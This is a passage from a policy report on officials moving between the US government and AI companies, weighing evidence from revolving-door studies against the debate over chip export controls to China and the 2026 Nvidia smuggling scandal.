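Recruiting from universities and non-profits, as the institute did in 2024, reduces the problem but does not remove it. Christiano came from a non-profit but had ties to the first two companies that agreed to let the institute test their models.

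## Counts of the moves and evidence from other fields

Individual careers such as Paul Christiano's cannot show how common these moves are, or whether they usually change what officials do. A campaign group has counted some of the moves into AI companies, and government auditors have counted moves from the Pentagon to its contractors. Economists have measured what happened when Senate aides, patent examiners and government lawyers took private jobs or were about to. Their results apply to some AI officials much better than to others.

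### Biden officials in the AI industry

The Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) listed 98 senior officials who had moved from the Biden administration to the AI industry by 3 August 2026. Nine days later, the group put the total at over 100 in a newsletter, *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026). OpenAI had hired 22 of them, Anthropic 14, Meta 9 and the data company Palantir 3.

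The researchers searched for people who had worked in the executive branch under Biden and now worked for AI companies or sat on their boards. They judged seniority by job titles and duties, then checked each career against professional biographies and government records. The group wants a future Democratic administration to keep such people out of senior posts, so it had a reason to find as many as it could. That motive does not make the names wrong, and the group invites corrections.

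Its broad definition of the AI industry includes model developers, chipmakers, defence companies, lobbying groups, investment firms with prominent AI holdings and consultancies with AI clients. The newsletter also mentions RAISE US, a worker-retraining non-profit co-led by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. These organisations want different things from chip policy, so a total that includes both Nvidia and Anthropic cannot show which policies former officials are pushing for.

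The definition also leaves out research institutes, so Saif Khan and Chris McGuire do not qualify through their institute jobs. It does include Steven Schram, a former State Department official who manages a child safety project at Meta. Because the list covers only Biden's staff, it omits Dean Ball and Thomas Lind and cannot be used to tell whether Democrats move to AI companies more often than Republicans.

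The most serious gap is that the count doesn't show how many officials went elsewhere. If 4,000 people, roughly the number of political posts, had held the senior jobs that the group searched, 98 would be about 2.5 percent of them. The total could be higher, because some officials are replaced during a four-year term and the list may include career staff. If it were 8,000, the share would be 1.2 percent.

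Even the right percentage would need to be compared with the rate among similar professionals outside government. If, for example, 2 percent of those professionals joined the AI industry over the same period, one would expect 80 moves from a group of 4,000 officials, or 160 from a group of 8,000. The 98 names would be somewhat more than expected in the first case and far fewer in the second.

Comparing companies raises the same problem. If OpenAI had twice as many employees as Anthropic, Anthropic's 14 former officials would make up a larger share of its staff than OpenAI's 22. Counts of hires also leave out other ways companies try to influence Washington, such as lobbying. Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, more than OpenAI, and another $1.54 million on outside firms.

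### OpenAI's recruits

The newsletter describes four of OpenAI's 22 recruits. Katrina Mulligan was a principal deputy assistant secretary of defense, working on special operations, and now leads OpenAI's national security partnerships with the government. Sasha Baker served at the Pentagon and on the NSC before joining OpenAI to work on national security policy. Morgan Dwyer and Benjamin Schwartz came from the Commerce Department office that subsidises American chip factories. Dwyer helped build the office's $39 billion investment portfolio, and Schwartz led its national security division.

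None of these descriptions mentions export controls. Mulligan's and Baker's experience would help a company that wants to sell AI to the military, and Dwyer and Schwartz know the industry that makes the chips OpenAI needs. The Revolving Door Project says such hires could give OpenAI a "leg up in defense contracting". That is plausible, but the group does not identify a contract that any of them helped win.

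Mulligan's move is the closest of the four to the traditional revolving door, in which officials leave the Pentagon to work for its suppliers. There is much better data on those moves than on moves into AI.

### Pentagon officials at defence contractors

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined 14 large defence contractors in *Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2021). It matched the Pentagon's records of everyone who left from 2014 to 2019 with tax records and the contractors' own staff data, so it could report how many people had left as well as how many of them the contractors employed.

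| Former Pentagon personnel | Left from 2014 to 2019 | Worked for the 14 contractors in 2019 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior officials and those who managed purchases | 100,660 | 1,718 | 1.7% |
| Everyone else | 1,397,222 | 35,314 | 2.5% |

The former acquisition officials who caused the most concern were less likely than others who left to work for the contractors covered in the news report *1,700 Former Acquisition Officials Moved on to Defense Contractors, Report Finds* (2021). Some may have retired, joined smaller firms or avoided these contractors because of legal restrictions. The headline gives only the larger-sounding figure of 1,700.

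The moves could be harmful even at a low rate, because one official who oversaw a large contract may matter more than a hundred who did not. About two-thirds of the former officials (1,144) worked for four companies: Raytheon, Northrop Grumman, General Dynamics and Lockheed Martin.

An earlier audit covered what such people did in their new jobs. In 2006, 52 contractors employed 2,435 former senior and purchasing officials. GAO estimated from a sample that at least 422 could have worked on contracts related to their former agencies, and at least nine on the same contracts they had overseen or made decisions about. The auditors did not set out to find violations, and there could have been a good reason for each assignment, according to GAO's *Defense Contracting*.

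The audits are mainly evidence about personal access, one of the five ways a move can affect policy. The others are favours, deliberately complicated rules, a shared outlook and selection. The audits show that many former officials could have used their contacts, but not whether the Pentagon paid more or bought worse weapons as a result.

### Lobbyists who lost their senator

There is better evidence that companies pay for access. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, studied whether clients paid former congressional aides who had become lobbyists for their expertise or for their connections. Experienced aides usually have both, so they looked at what happened when the politician a lobbyist had worked for left Congress. The lobbyist knew as much about legislation as before, but no longer had a former boss in office.

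The study combined lobbying firms' half-yearly reports from 1998 to 2008 with records of who had worked for whom in Congress. It compared each lobbyist's revenue before and after their former boss left office. To keep changes in party fortunes from distorting the result, it also compared that revenue with the revenue of lobbyists whose former bosses belonged to the same party and chamber but stayed in office.

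When a senator left office, the lobbying revenue of the senator's former aides fell by 24 percent on average, or about $182,000 a year for a typical aide. Revenue showed no sign of declining beforehand, fell within six months of the departure, and was still about 20 percent lower three years later. The average effect of a House member's departure was much smaller and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

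The politician's power made a large difference. Lobbyists' revenue fell by 36 percent when a senator they had worked for had served on the Finance Committee, and by 35 percent when a House member they had worked for had served on Ways and Means, which handles taxes. Those whose former bosses had served on none of the main budget committees saw no clear change.

This is strong evidence for personal access, though it measures what clients paid rather than what they got, and they may have overestimated what a connection could do for them. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues also warn that former agency staff may rely less on connections and more on expertise than former congressional aides do. Dwidar and Thomas (2024), in *The Limits of the Revolving Door*, similarly argue that lobbying an agency has a "steep learning curve", which would make a former official's knowledge valuable even after their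 colleagues have left.

If White House connections lose value in the same way, Lind's were worth more to OpenAI than Tarun Chhabra's were to Anthropic.

### Patent examiners and their future employers

The best evidence that officials favour companies they may later work for comes from patent examiners. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) examined about a million decisions by the US patent office from 2001 to 2015. Many examiners leave after a few years for much better-paid jobs at law firms that file patent applications for inventors, so examiners often rule on applications from firms that could soon hire them.

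Examiners who left for such firms granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to the firm that later hired them than to other firms. Comparing each examiner's decisions about the future employer with the same examiner's decisions about other firms gave a similar result, so the difference does not simply reflect generous examiners or firms with good applications. Examiners also had little chance to pick easy applications from a favoured firm, because the office assigned applications almost at random within each technical field.

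An examiner might still have granted more patents to a firm because he or she admired its work, and joined it for the same reason. Several further tests make that less likely:

- Examiners were also more generous to other firms in the same postal district as their future employer, by 6.2 to 11 percent, as if they were keeping several possible employers happy.
- They favoured their future employers most in years when firms were hiring many examiners, and less during recessions.
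- Those who later left granted more patents to firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to look for work. Examiners who stayed at the patent office did not.

The extra patents also seem to have been worse. Later patents cited them 21 to 27 percent less often than other patents, which is a common sign of lower quality.

Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that none of this proves an explicit bargain. An examiner who avoids annoying a possible employer would produce the same pattern. They add that the prospect of a good private job may attract talented people to the patent office and make them work harder.

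### Lawyers at the securities regulator

A study of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, found nearly the opposite. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting from 1990 to 2007. About 31 percent of the lawyers left for private law firms, many of which defend companies against the SEC.

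A lawyer who wants such a job could go easy on the firm's clients, or could be tough to show that he or she knows how to win these cases. The study measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case and whether the lawyer charged the company's chief executive.

The lawyers who left the SEC were no softer on average than those who stayed, and they won higher damages in cases that involved money. The toughest tended to join firms that specialised in defending clients against the SEC. On average, lawyers who joined a firm at the 75th percentile for SEC work had won 28 percent higher damages than those who joined a firm with a typical amount. Their cases were also 6.8 percent more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4 percent more likely to involve charges against the chief executive.

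On some measures, however, lawyers who joined specialist firms had been more lenient if they had worked in Washington, close to senior SEC officials, or if their new firm already employed many former SEC staff. This pattern is more consistent with an exchange of favours or contacts than with a display of skill.

The study also looked at lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms and found no consistent difference in how they handled cases. This is weak evidence against the idea that people bring an industry's outlook into government, at least among trial lawyers, whose job is to win.

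On average, the results are evidence against favours. They also do not fit any of the other four explanations well, although wanting to show off expertise resembles the motive for making rules complicated. The study did not test whether officials wrote worse rules for that reason. It also could not include the cases that the SEC chose not to bring, where a favour would be easiest to hide.

Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, found the research inconclusive on SEC staff who do not run the agency, such as the lawyers in this study, and turned to the risk from its leaders. They argue that the SEC's division heads may expose the agency to cultural biases, according to a literature review, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025). This would be a case of shared outlook, but it is an argument about risk, not a measured effect like the one at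 the patent office.

A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog concludes that the revolving door can look desirable at one agency and not at another. The patent and SEC results support that. A patent examiner can please a law firm by granting its application, while an SEC lawyer can impress one by winning in court against companies like the firm's clients.

### How AI companies influence policy

Research on AI policy has mostly examined how companies seek influence, because too few rules are settled to measure the results of that influence. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed experts in 17 sessions in early 2024. The experts included a congressional staffer, academics and people at think tanks, but no one then working for a developer of general-purpose AI models. Wei was a fellow at RAND, the institute led by Jason Matheny.

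The experts' most common answer, given in 15 of the 17 interviews, was that companies influenced policy by shaping which problems and solutions officials discussed. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy such as lobbying and private meetings, ten mentioned influence through academics, and nine mentioned control over information. The revolving door was not among the six most common answers.

They disagreed about how much the revolving door mattered. Two thought it was not yet a major issue. Others expected it to grow once the government began to enforce AI rules. One thought it could reach the scale seen in the defence industry, and expected companies to compete to hire whoever wrote the first rules because of that person's many connections.

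Chhabra did not change sides, but the interviews include an example of someone who seems to have. Cédric O, a former senior French official known as a critic of the technology industry, co-founded the AI developer Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption that would help it under the EU's AI Act.

A former congressional staffer described something closer to selection, saying that companies can support "people who genuinely have ideological commitments that happen to line up with theirs" instead of paying anyone to change their mind.

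Wei and colleagues say that regulatory capture requires a policy that harms the public interest and industry influence that brought it about. A company can therefore benefit from a good policy without having captured anyone. To show that the 2022 chip controls resulted from capture, a critic would have to show that they harmed the public and that AI companies caused the government to adopt them. A job at Anthropic three years later is not proof of either. Nvidia's influence on the decision to allow H200 chip sales to China is better documented, but people still disagree about whether those sales harmed the public.

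Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy by early 2024. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about strict rules that would keep out smaller competitors. One thought the worry about strict rules made little sense when training a leading model could cost a billion dollars. *Law Proofing the Future* takes the opposite view, arguing that large technology companies will shape rules written for new technologies because they have much more at stake than the average voter. Neither work measures how often companies shape AI policy in this way, and chip controls fit neither description well, since they restrict chip sellers while helping some of their customers.

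In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied one formal channel of influence, using 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. They found little sign that companies were overwhelming officials with technical evidence. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and trade associations cited about 1.7 times as many.

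Companies may not need citations if officials already trust them, and they can make their case in private meetings. The Tran and colleagues result does not show how much former officials help companies in those meetings. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* catalogues a wider range of methods and compares them with those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. The catalogue helps to show what to look for, but evidence that companies often use a method does not show whether it changed a particular rule.

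### What carries over to export controls

The studies are most useful for AI officials who do similar work to the people in them.

| Person in AI policy | Closest group studied | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| BIS official who reviews export licences | Patent examiners | Other departments also have a say |
| Tester at CAISI | Patent examiners and SEC lawyers | Few possible employers, and many results are secret |
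| NSC official who designs a chip rule | None | One rule affects every company |
| Former official who lobbies for an AI company | Former Senate aides | Knowledge of an agency may outlast contacts there |
| Pentagon official hired by OpenAI | Pentagon officials at contractors | OpenAI has many customers outside the military |

The patent study gives more reason to worry about licensing than about the 2022 controls. Like a patent examiner, a licensing official decides whether a particular company gets what it wants. But the companies applying for chip licences are mostly exporters such as Nvidia, so a favour to a future employer would mean approving sales to China, the opposite of what critics suspect Chhabra of doing. Decisions about which foreign firms to put on the Entity List could create a similar temptation, because leaving a firm off the list helps its American suppliers.

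The SEC study is harder to apply to chip policy, because strictness means something different there. If an SEC lawyer won large damages and then joined a firm that defended such companies, the damages were evidence against a favour. But an official who tightens chip controls and then joins Anthropic may have been showing skill, doing the company a favour or simply acting on belief, and an outsider couldn't tell which. Strictness is better evidence against a favour when the official then joins Nvidia.

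The finding about lobbyists probably applies best to AI, since former officials in any field have contacts in government. But chip policy depends on career staff as well as political appointees, and career staff usually stay when the administration changes, so some contacts may remain useful for longer.

No study of the officials who designed the chip controls could be as precise as the patent study. Tabakovic and Wollmann had a million decisions, assigned almost at random, while only a handful of officials led work on a few major chip rules. Researchers have to judge those officials' careers case by case, from what the officials wrote and whom they met. Licensing is better suited to a statistical study because BIS makes many separate decisions. With records of who handled each application and where that person later worked, researchers could check whether licensing officials had favored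 companies that later hired them.

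## Whether these careers narrow the export-control debate

Even if no official ever did a future employer a favour, the revolving door could still harm policy by limiting what Congress and the public hear about it. That claim rests on three premises:

- The people who write the chip controls also assess them from research institutes and testify about them to Congress.
- These people share a view of AI as a race with China.
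- Congress and the public therefore hear other views less often.

### Who testified

Fourteen people testified at four hearings on AI, chips and China between November 2025 and June 2026.

| Hearing | Witness | Former office | Employer at the time | Position on chip sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House, 20 November 2025 | Dean Ball | OSTP | Foundation for American Innovation | Took none |
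| | Chris McGuire | State Department and NSC | Council on Foreign Relations | Defended the controls |
| | Kevin Wolf | Assistant secretary of commerce | Akin Gump, a law firm | Not reported |
| Senate, 2 December 2025 | Gregory Allen | Pentagon AI centre | CSIS | Defended the controls but called their execution flawed |
| | Tarun Chhabra | NSC | Anthropic; Hoover Institution | Against |
| | Chris Miller | None listed | Tufts University; American Enterprise Institute | Against large sales |
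| | James Mulvenon | None listed | Pamir Consulting | Against |
| House, 14 January 2026 | Matt Pottinger | Deputy national security adviser | Foundation for Defense of Democracies | Against |
| | Jon Finer | Principal deputy national security adviser | Not reported | Against |
| | Oren Cass | None listed | American Compass | Against |
| Senate, 11 June 2026 | David Feith | State Department and NSC | Hudson Institute | Against |
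| | Mike Flynn | None listed | Information Technology Industry Council | Not reported |
| | Will Rinehart | None listed | American Enterprise Institute | Not reported |
| | Sarah Myers West | Federal Trade Commission adviser | AI Now Institute | Not reported; spoke about AI's risks to the economy |

Of the fourteen witnesses, nine had held federal posts, nine defended the controls or opposed large chip sales, and six did both. Miller, Mulvenon and Cass opposed sales without having worked on the policy in government, so people can hold that view without a career in office. No witness is reported to have asked for more sales to China.

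Only McGuire and Chhabra came from the NSC team behind the 2022 controls, though Finer was deputy national security adviser when Biden approved them. Saif Khan did not testify, but Miller and later Feith, at separate hearings, relied on an Institute for Progress study he co-wrote. Miller (2025), in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, gave senators the study's estimate that China would probably make less than 5 percent as many advanced chips as the West in 2026 and 2027. The study combined government, industry and press estimates, so the low figure is not just Khan's opinion. But a mistake in combining them would have misled senators at both hearings, even though Miller is a professor who had never worked on the controls.

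McGuire's testimony is the clearest case of someone assessing a policy he had helped to write. In *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025), he concluded that the equipment controls were working, "but not well enough." He reported that China bought 90 of ASML's immersion lithography machines in 2024, compared with 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. He also reported that ASML and Tokyo Electron had more than tripled their revenue from Chinese customers that American companies could not supply.

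McGuire used those figures to argue for extending the controls to allied companies and to every tool that handles 300-millimetre wafers, the size used for all advanced chips. A sceptic could use the same figures to argue that the controls had cost American companies sales without stopping China. McGuire may be right, but someone who has spent years building a policy is more likely to look for ways to repair it than to ask whether it should be dropped.

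### Who chose the witnesses

Committee chairs choose most witnesses, and the minority party usually invites at least one. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, chaired the November hearing, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Subcommittee Hearing Notice* (2025). He opened it by saying that America had to close the loopholes in its export controls, Medill on the Hill reported in *House committee warns export control loopholes are accelerating China's chipmaking* (2025). Pete Ricketts, who chaired the December hearing, was also pushing for tighter rules.

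These chairs wanted stricter controls before the witnesses spoke, and lawmakers may have invited people who agreed with them. The panels are therefore weak evidence that former officials persuaded Congress. The chairs' hearing topics also left little room to ask whether the controls were a good idea. For example, Pottinger's January testimony, published by FDD as *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), was for a hearing of the same name.

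Four hearings are also a small and selective sample. On the day Pottinger attacked chip sales, Michael Kratsios defended them before another House committee. Charles Wessner, a scholar of innovation policy, warned in other House testimony that controls might speed up China's efforts to replace American technology. He thought Chinese companies had already made substantial progress in chipmaking equipment and materials, but he still considered controls an important tool.

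Some of the missing witnesses stayed away by choice. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, invited Nvidia's Jensen Huang to the June hearing, but he refused to appear, according to Legis1. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), she also complained that the committee would not hear from Trump administration officials. Huang and those officials were the people best placed to defend the sales.

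### The race with China

The former officials tend to describe AI as a race, but so do many people who disagree with them about chips. Both the Biden and Trump administrations had compared the AI race to the space race (Allen, 2025, *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). David Sacks warned that the United States would probably stop being the world's leading country if it lost. Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Banking Committee, told Huang in December 2026 that "losing this race is not an option" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

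Chhabra and Sacks both wanted to win the AI race, but they disagreed about what to do with chips. Chhabra wanted to keep American chips from China, while Sacks wanted to get other countries to build on them.

In *The AI Race With China Is a Lie*, the journalist Leighton Woodhouse rejects the idea of a race altogether and argues that technology companies use fear of China to escape regulation. He cites a 2023 essay by the investor Marc Andreessen that set out five proposals for beating China, three of which amounted to leaving AI companies alone. He also thinks it inconsistent of Sacks to warn of a Chinese victory and then support selling China chips. Huang was more consistent. He told CNN in 2025 that he did not think it mattered who got there first, a view that suited his business because he hoped to sell to both sides.

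The value of a short lead depends on how AI develops. If AI suddenly becomes far more capable, the country that reaches that point a few months early could gain a lasting advantage, and delaying China would be worth major sacrifices. A few months matter much less if AI spreads through the economy over decades. Miller expected the slower course but still opposed large chip sales, because he argued that America's lead in computing power helps offset China's far larger supply of spare electricity. One can therefore support the controls without expecting a sudden leap that gives one country a lasting advantage.

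The debate was narrowest on whether to race at all. No one at the four hearings is reported to have argued that racing could make AI more dangerous, as Open Philanthropy had warned in 2019. Nor is anyone reported to have suggested using access to chips as leverage in talks with China about AI, an idea that had appealed to Biden's Treasury. The former officials contributed to this narrowness, but presidents, committee chairs and investors who had not worked at CSET or the NSC used the same language.

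### Opponents inside government and at institutes

The officials who made the policy had heard the case against it from colleagues. Treasury, Commerce and the US Trade Representative all resisted the 2022 chip ban. In December 2024, near the end of her term, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told The Wall Street Journal that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand" and that investing in American industry mattered more than controls. Her department had announced new chip controls that month.

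Established institutes have also published criticism. CSIS, which takes no policy positions, published an analysis arguing against the GAIN AI Act. The Council on Foreign Relations published Sebastian Mallaby's discussion with McGuire about the limits of export controls. Allen, who works at CSIS, has repeatedly criticised how the government carried out the controls.

For much of 2025 and 2026, people inside government who wanted tighter controls had trouble being heard. According to the Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, some Commerce Department staff lost their jobs for advocating them, and the House Select Committee on China, which had long pressed for restrictions, was pushed aside while Trump sought better relations with Beijing.

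### Nvidia's access to the president

Huang was able to make his case to policymakers without testifying. On 3 December 2025, the day after Chhabra and the others testified, he met Trump and then Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee. The committee's Democrats were not invited and called for him to testify in public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). He told reporters that he supported export controls but that they had not slowed China. He also said the United States could not offer China weakened chips, because China would not accept them.

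Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, skipped the meeting with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang. He said he did not consider Huang "an objective, credible source" on chip sales, according to AP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans* (2025).

Within days Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, with the government taking 25 percent of the proceeds. The meeting may not have decided the matter, since Sacks and others had been arguing for sales for months, but a nearly united panel of expert witnesses could not prevent the sales. By late 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of about 880,000 of Nvidia's and AMD's less advanced chips to Chinese buyers, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026).

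Huang told the Senate that he had also donated $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom and attended a $1 million dinner at Mar-a-Lago, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Warren said he had given another $1 million to Trump's inauguration, and suggested that these gifts explained why the administration allowed the chip exports. The payments are documented, but there is no record of their effect, and the same caution applies to Open Philanthropy's grants to CSET.

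### The case against the controls and the reply

Huang argues that keeping American chips out of China protects Chinese chipmakers from competition at home and so makes them stronger abroad. He has estimated China's AI market at $50 billion.

There is good evidence that American restrictions made China more determined to replace foreign technology. Allen told the Senate that Chinese leaders took the US action against the telecoms company ZTE in 2018 as a warning. The next year, the memory-chip maker YMTC began removing American technology from its supply chain. YMTC and its suppliers assigned more than 800 people to the work, although no major US controls applied to the company yet.

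But Allen distinguished China's desire to replace American technology from its ability to do so. China came to dominate solar cells and made rapid gains in electric vehicles without American controls to spur it. Huawei was already close to the leaders before the controls began. In 2018 it launched a phone chip made with a 7-nanometre process only weeks after Apple did, and in 2019 a 7-nanometre AI chip, a year before Nvidia. The first Trump administration then cut Huawei off from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made its chips. China's best chipmaker, SMIC, had been stuck at 7 nanometres for years by the time Allen testified.

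That is some of the best evidence that controls can hold China back, and the policy behind it predates Biden's NSC team. Still, Allen concluded that the controls had both helped and hindered Chinese companies, depending on the product and the year.

Another argument for selling is that it keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Ball acknowledged in his testimony that Nvidia and AMD could lose the worldwide community of developers who write software for their products because of chip controls. Much like Buchanan and Pottinger, Mulvenon (2025) argued in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that Beijing would replace Nvidia as soon as it could. Feith added that selling chips to Chinese companies would help them build better models and cloud services and then compete with American companies elsewhere.

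Mulvenon said China's military was still designing American technology into its systems because it worked better, despite Beijing's orders to use Chinese products. That supports his warning about military use, but it also suggests that China's dependence on American technology can last longer than Beijing wants, as Huang claims.

Huang's claim that the controls have not slowed China is harder to test. Allen quoted Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, as saying in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on chips, not money. Liang also said Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power to get the same results. Chinese executives may have hoped such complaints would get the bans lifted, but they had no obvious reason to exaggerate their weakness to their own investors and customers.

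### Sacks, Amodei and the charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture and blamed it for a rush of state AI laws that he said was damaging start-ups.

Dario Amodei replied a week later in a statement, pointing out that SB 53, the California safety law Anthropic had supported, exempted developers with annual revenue below $500 million. He wrote that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. He also noted that the company had given up revenue by refusing Chinese-owned customers. In his view, the real danger to American leadership was filling Chinese data centres with American chips.

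The exemption is a good answer to the charge about start-ups, because a law that exempts small companies would do little to keep them out of the market. But it doesn't address chip controls. Amodei raised those himself, and stricter ones would hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Sacks held stakes in hundreds of technology companies. If a financial interest were enough to dismiss an argument, readers would have to dismiss both men's arguments.

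Huang also attacked his opponents' motives. He called the term "China hawk", used for people who favour a tougher line on Beijing, an unpatriotic "badge of shame".

### When the source of an argument matters

Whether an argument is true does not depend on who makes it. For example, the number of AI chips China will make next year does not depend on who pays the researcher estimating it. But few people have time to check every claim, and someone with an interest in the answer may leave out inconvenient facts, even unintentionally.

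How much an argument needs checking depends mainly on how much of it the audience has to take on trust. Feith's comparison of American and Chinese chips draws partly on product plans that Nvidia and Huawei published, so another researcher can repeat it. His smuggling figures need more care because smugglers hide what they do. The highest estimate he cited was more than five times the lowest.

Claims based on private information need the most checking. Nvidia knows far more than outsiders about who buys its chips, and former officials know what happened in meetings whose records remain closed. Most listeners cannot verify Huang's statement that his company has found no smuggling, or McGuire's account of the options Biden's staff considered. For such claims, it is especially useful to know who else pays the speaker, and to hear from someone who has access to the same information but a different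 interest.

In December 2026, Huang told the Senate that computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled into China. Statements that hurt the speaker, as this one did, usually need less checking.

### The Nvidia scandal of November 2026

Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 over an affair with Alice Huang (no relation), a former executive at Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. US officials suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence, but he says he did not believe she was a spy and never gave her confidential information. Nvidia's board reinstated him eleven days later, citing "input from senior levels of the United States government," according to ChinaTalk's *Jensen Returns*. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List the same day.

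The dates of the Megaspeed investigation matter more for export policy than the affair, which drew most of the attention. According to AFP's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports following Nvidia scandal* (2026), the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on a list of companies it would not sell to. At the Senate hearing, Huang said Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had done so after Megaspeed blocked some Nvidia inspections.

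In November 2025 Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed five months earlier, and Congress dropped the GAIN AI Act shortly after he spoke. Warren read his words back to him at the hearing, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. Huang replied that Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe that Megaspeed diverted chips, and that he had learned of the sales ban only "sometime later."

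The government has not proved its suspicions about Megaspeed. Reuters' *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026) reports that the company had $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware covered by the controls, but that figure does not show how many chips reached China. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed and was still looking. Prosecutors are treating Nvidia as a witness, not a target, and might not charge anyone, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas*.

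Other cases are stronger evidence that an organised trade exists. In August 2026, Taiwanese authorities charged several people with smuggling 74 Nvidia servers into China, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have*. Huang had once insisted that the company's servers were too big to smuggle. In an American case, prosecutors say that smugglers set up dummy servers to fool inspectors and used a hairdryer to remove labels.

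Those who had warned about smuggling were therefore right that it was serious and that Nvidia's assurances were not enough. Mulvenon had pointed to it in December 2025, and Feith cited a press investigation of Megaspeed five months before the scandal. But Miller told the same Senate panel as Mulvenon that he saw no evidence of smuggling large enough to affect the strategic balance. The scandal weakened that view without disproving it, because it produced new suspects and cases but no reliable count of the smuggled chips.

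The smuggling also weakened Huang's argument that the controls had not slowed China. If Chinese developers were using large numbers of banned chips, their progress shows little about how they would have done under controls that worked. But critics of the controls can fairly reply that a policy this hard to enforce may never work as its designers intended.

Chinese companies obtained much of their computing power legally. Chips rented in foreign data centres supplied about two-fifths of China's AI computing power, according to an estimate in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*. Chinese technology companies lease about 65 percent of the data-centre capacity in Johor, a Malaysian state next to Singapore. The former officials had warned about this gap in the controls too, and the November 2026 rule addressed it.

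### Who was asked to explain it

Journalists and podcast hosts turned to many of the same former officials. McGuire appeared on at least four programmes in November. The first was an interview on WBUR, a public radio station. Its summary, *Amid Nvidia scandal, lawmakers push for tighter controls on AI chip exports* (2026), gave his post at the Council on Foreign Relations but not his years at the NSC. He then appeared on two ChinaTalk episodes, each with another former Biden official, and on the Council's *Nvidia, China, and Chip Export Controls*. Khan spoke to The Wall Street Journal, and Ben Buchanan spoke to NPR.

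There was a practical reason to ask them, because the November rule was long and technical and McGuire could explain it on the day it appeared. He told ChinaTalk that it revived a Biden-era restriction on Chinese companies' use of TSMC, which Commerce had not been enforcing. He also criticised the rule for not applying inside the United States, saying he expected Chinese companies to rent computing power in Northern Virginia instead.

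McGuire was therefore praising the return of a policy from the administration he had served, to a host and a former colleague who also welcomed it. An opponent of the controls could have asked whether the new licensing system would work better than the old one, or whether it would just move the trade to other countries. McGuire raised the second point himself, but as a reason for a wider rule. These interviews are the best evidence that a small group dominates the public explanation of the controls, although four programmes and two quotations are only a small part of the coverage.

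House members interviewed Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in private on 1 December and Teter the next day, and the Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang in public on 3 December. Huang had described Teter as responsible for Nvidia's compliance with export controls, but Teter told lawmakers he was not in charge of it. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Nvidia probably had controls fit for a video game company, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

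Neither Huang nor Teter could say why the Commerce Department took until November 2026 to put Megaspeed on the Entity List. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due to testify on 17 December, and the Senate committee has authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear, according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*.

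## What ethics law permits and what reformers propose

American ethics law allows almost all the career moves that critics of AI policy object to. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Post-Employment, “Revolving Door,” Laws for Federal Personnel*, the law restricts how former officials may lobby the government for an employer but lets them choose their employer, with narrow exceptions such as those for procurement officials and bank examiners. Officials face stricter rules while they are still in office.

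### Limits on former officials

The main law is section 207 of title 18 of the US Code, *Restrictions on former officers, employees, and elected officials*. It sets out four main bans, which carry criminal penalties and apply when former officials contact the government for someone else, intending to influence a decision.

| Length | Who must obey it | What they may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | Everyone who worked in the executive branch | Represent anyone in a matter between specific parties that they worked on personally and substantially |
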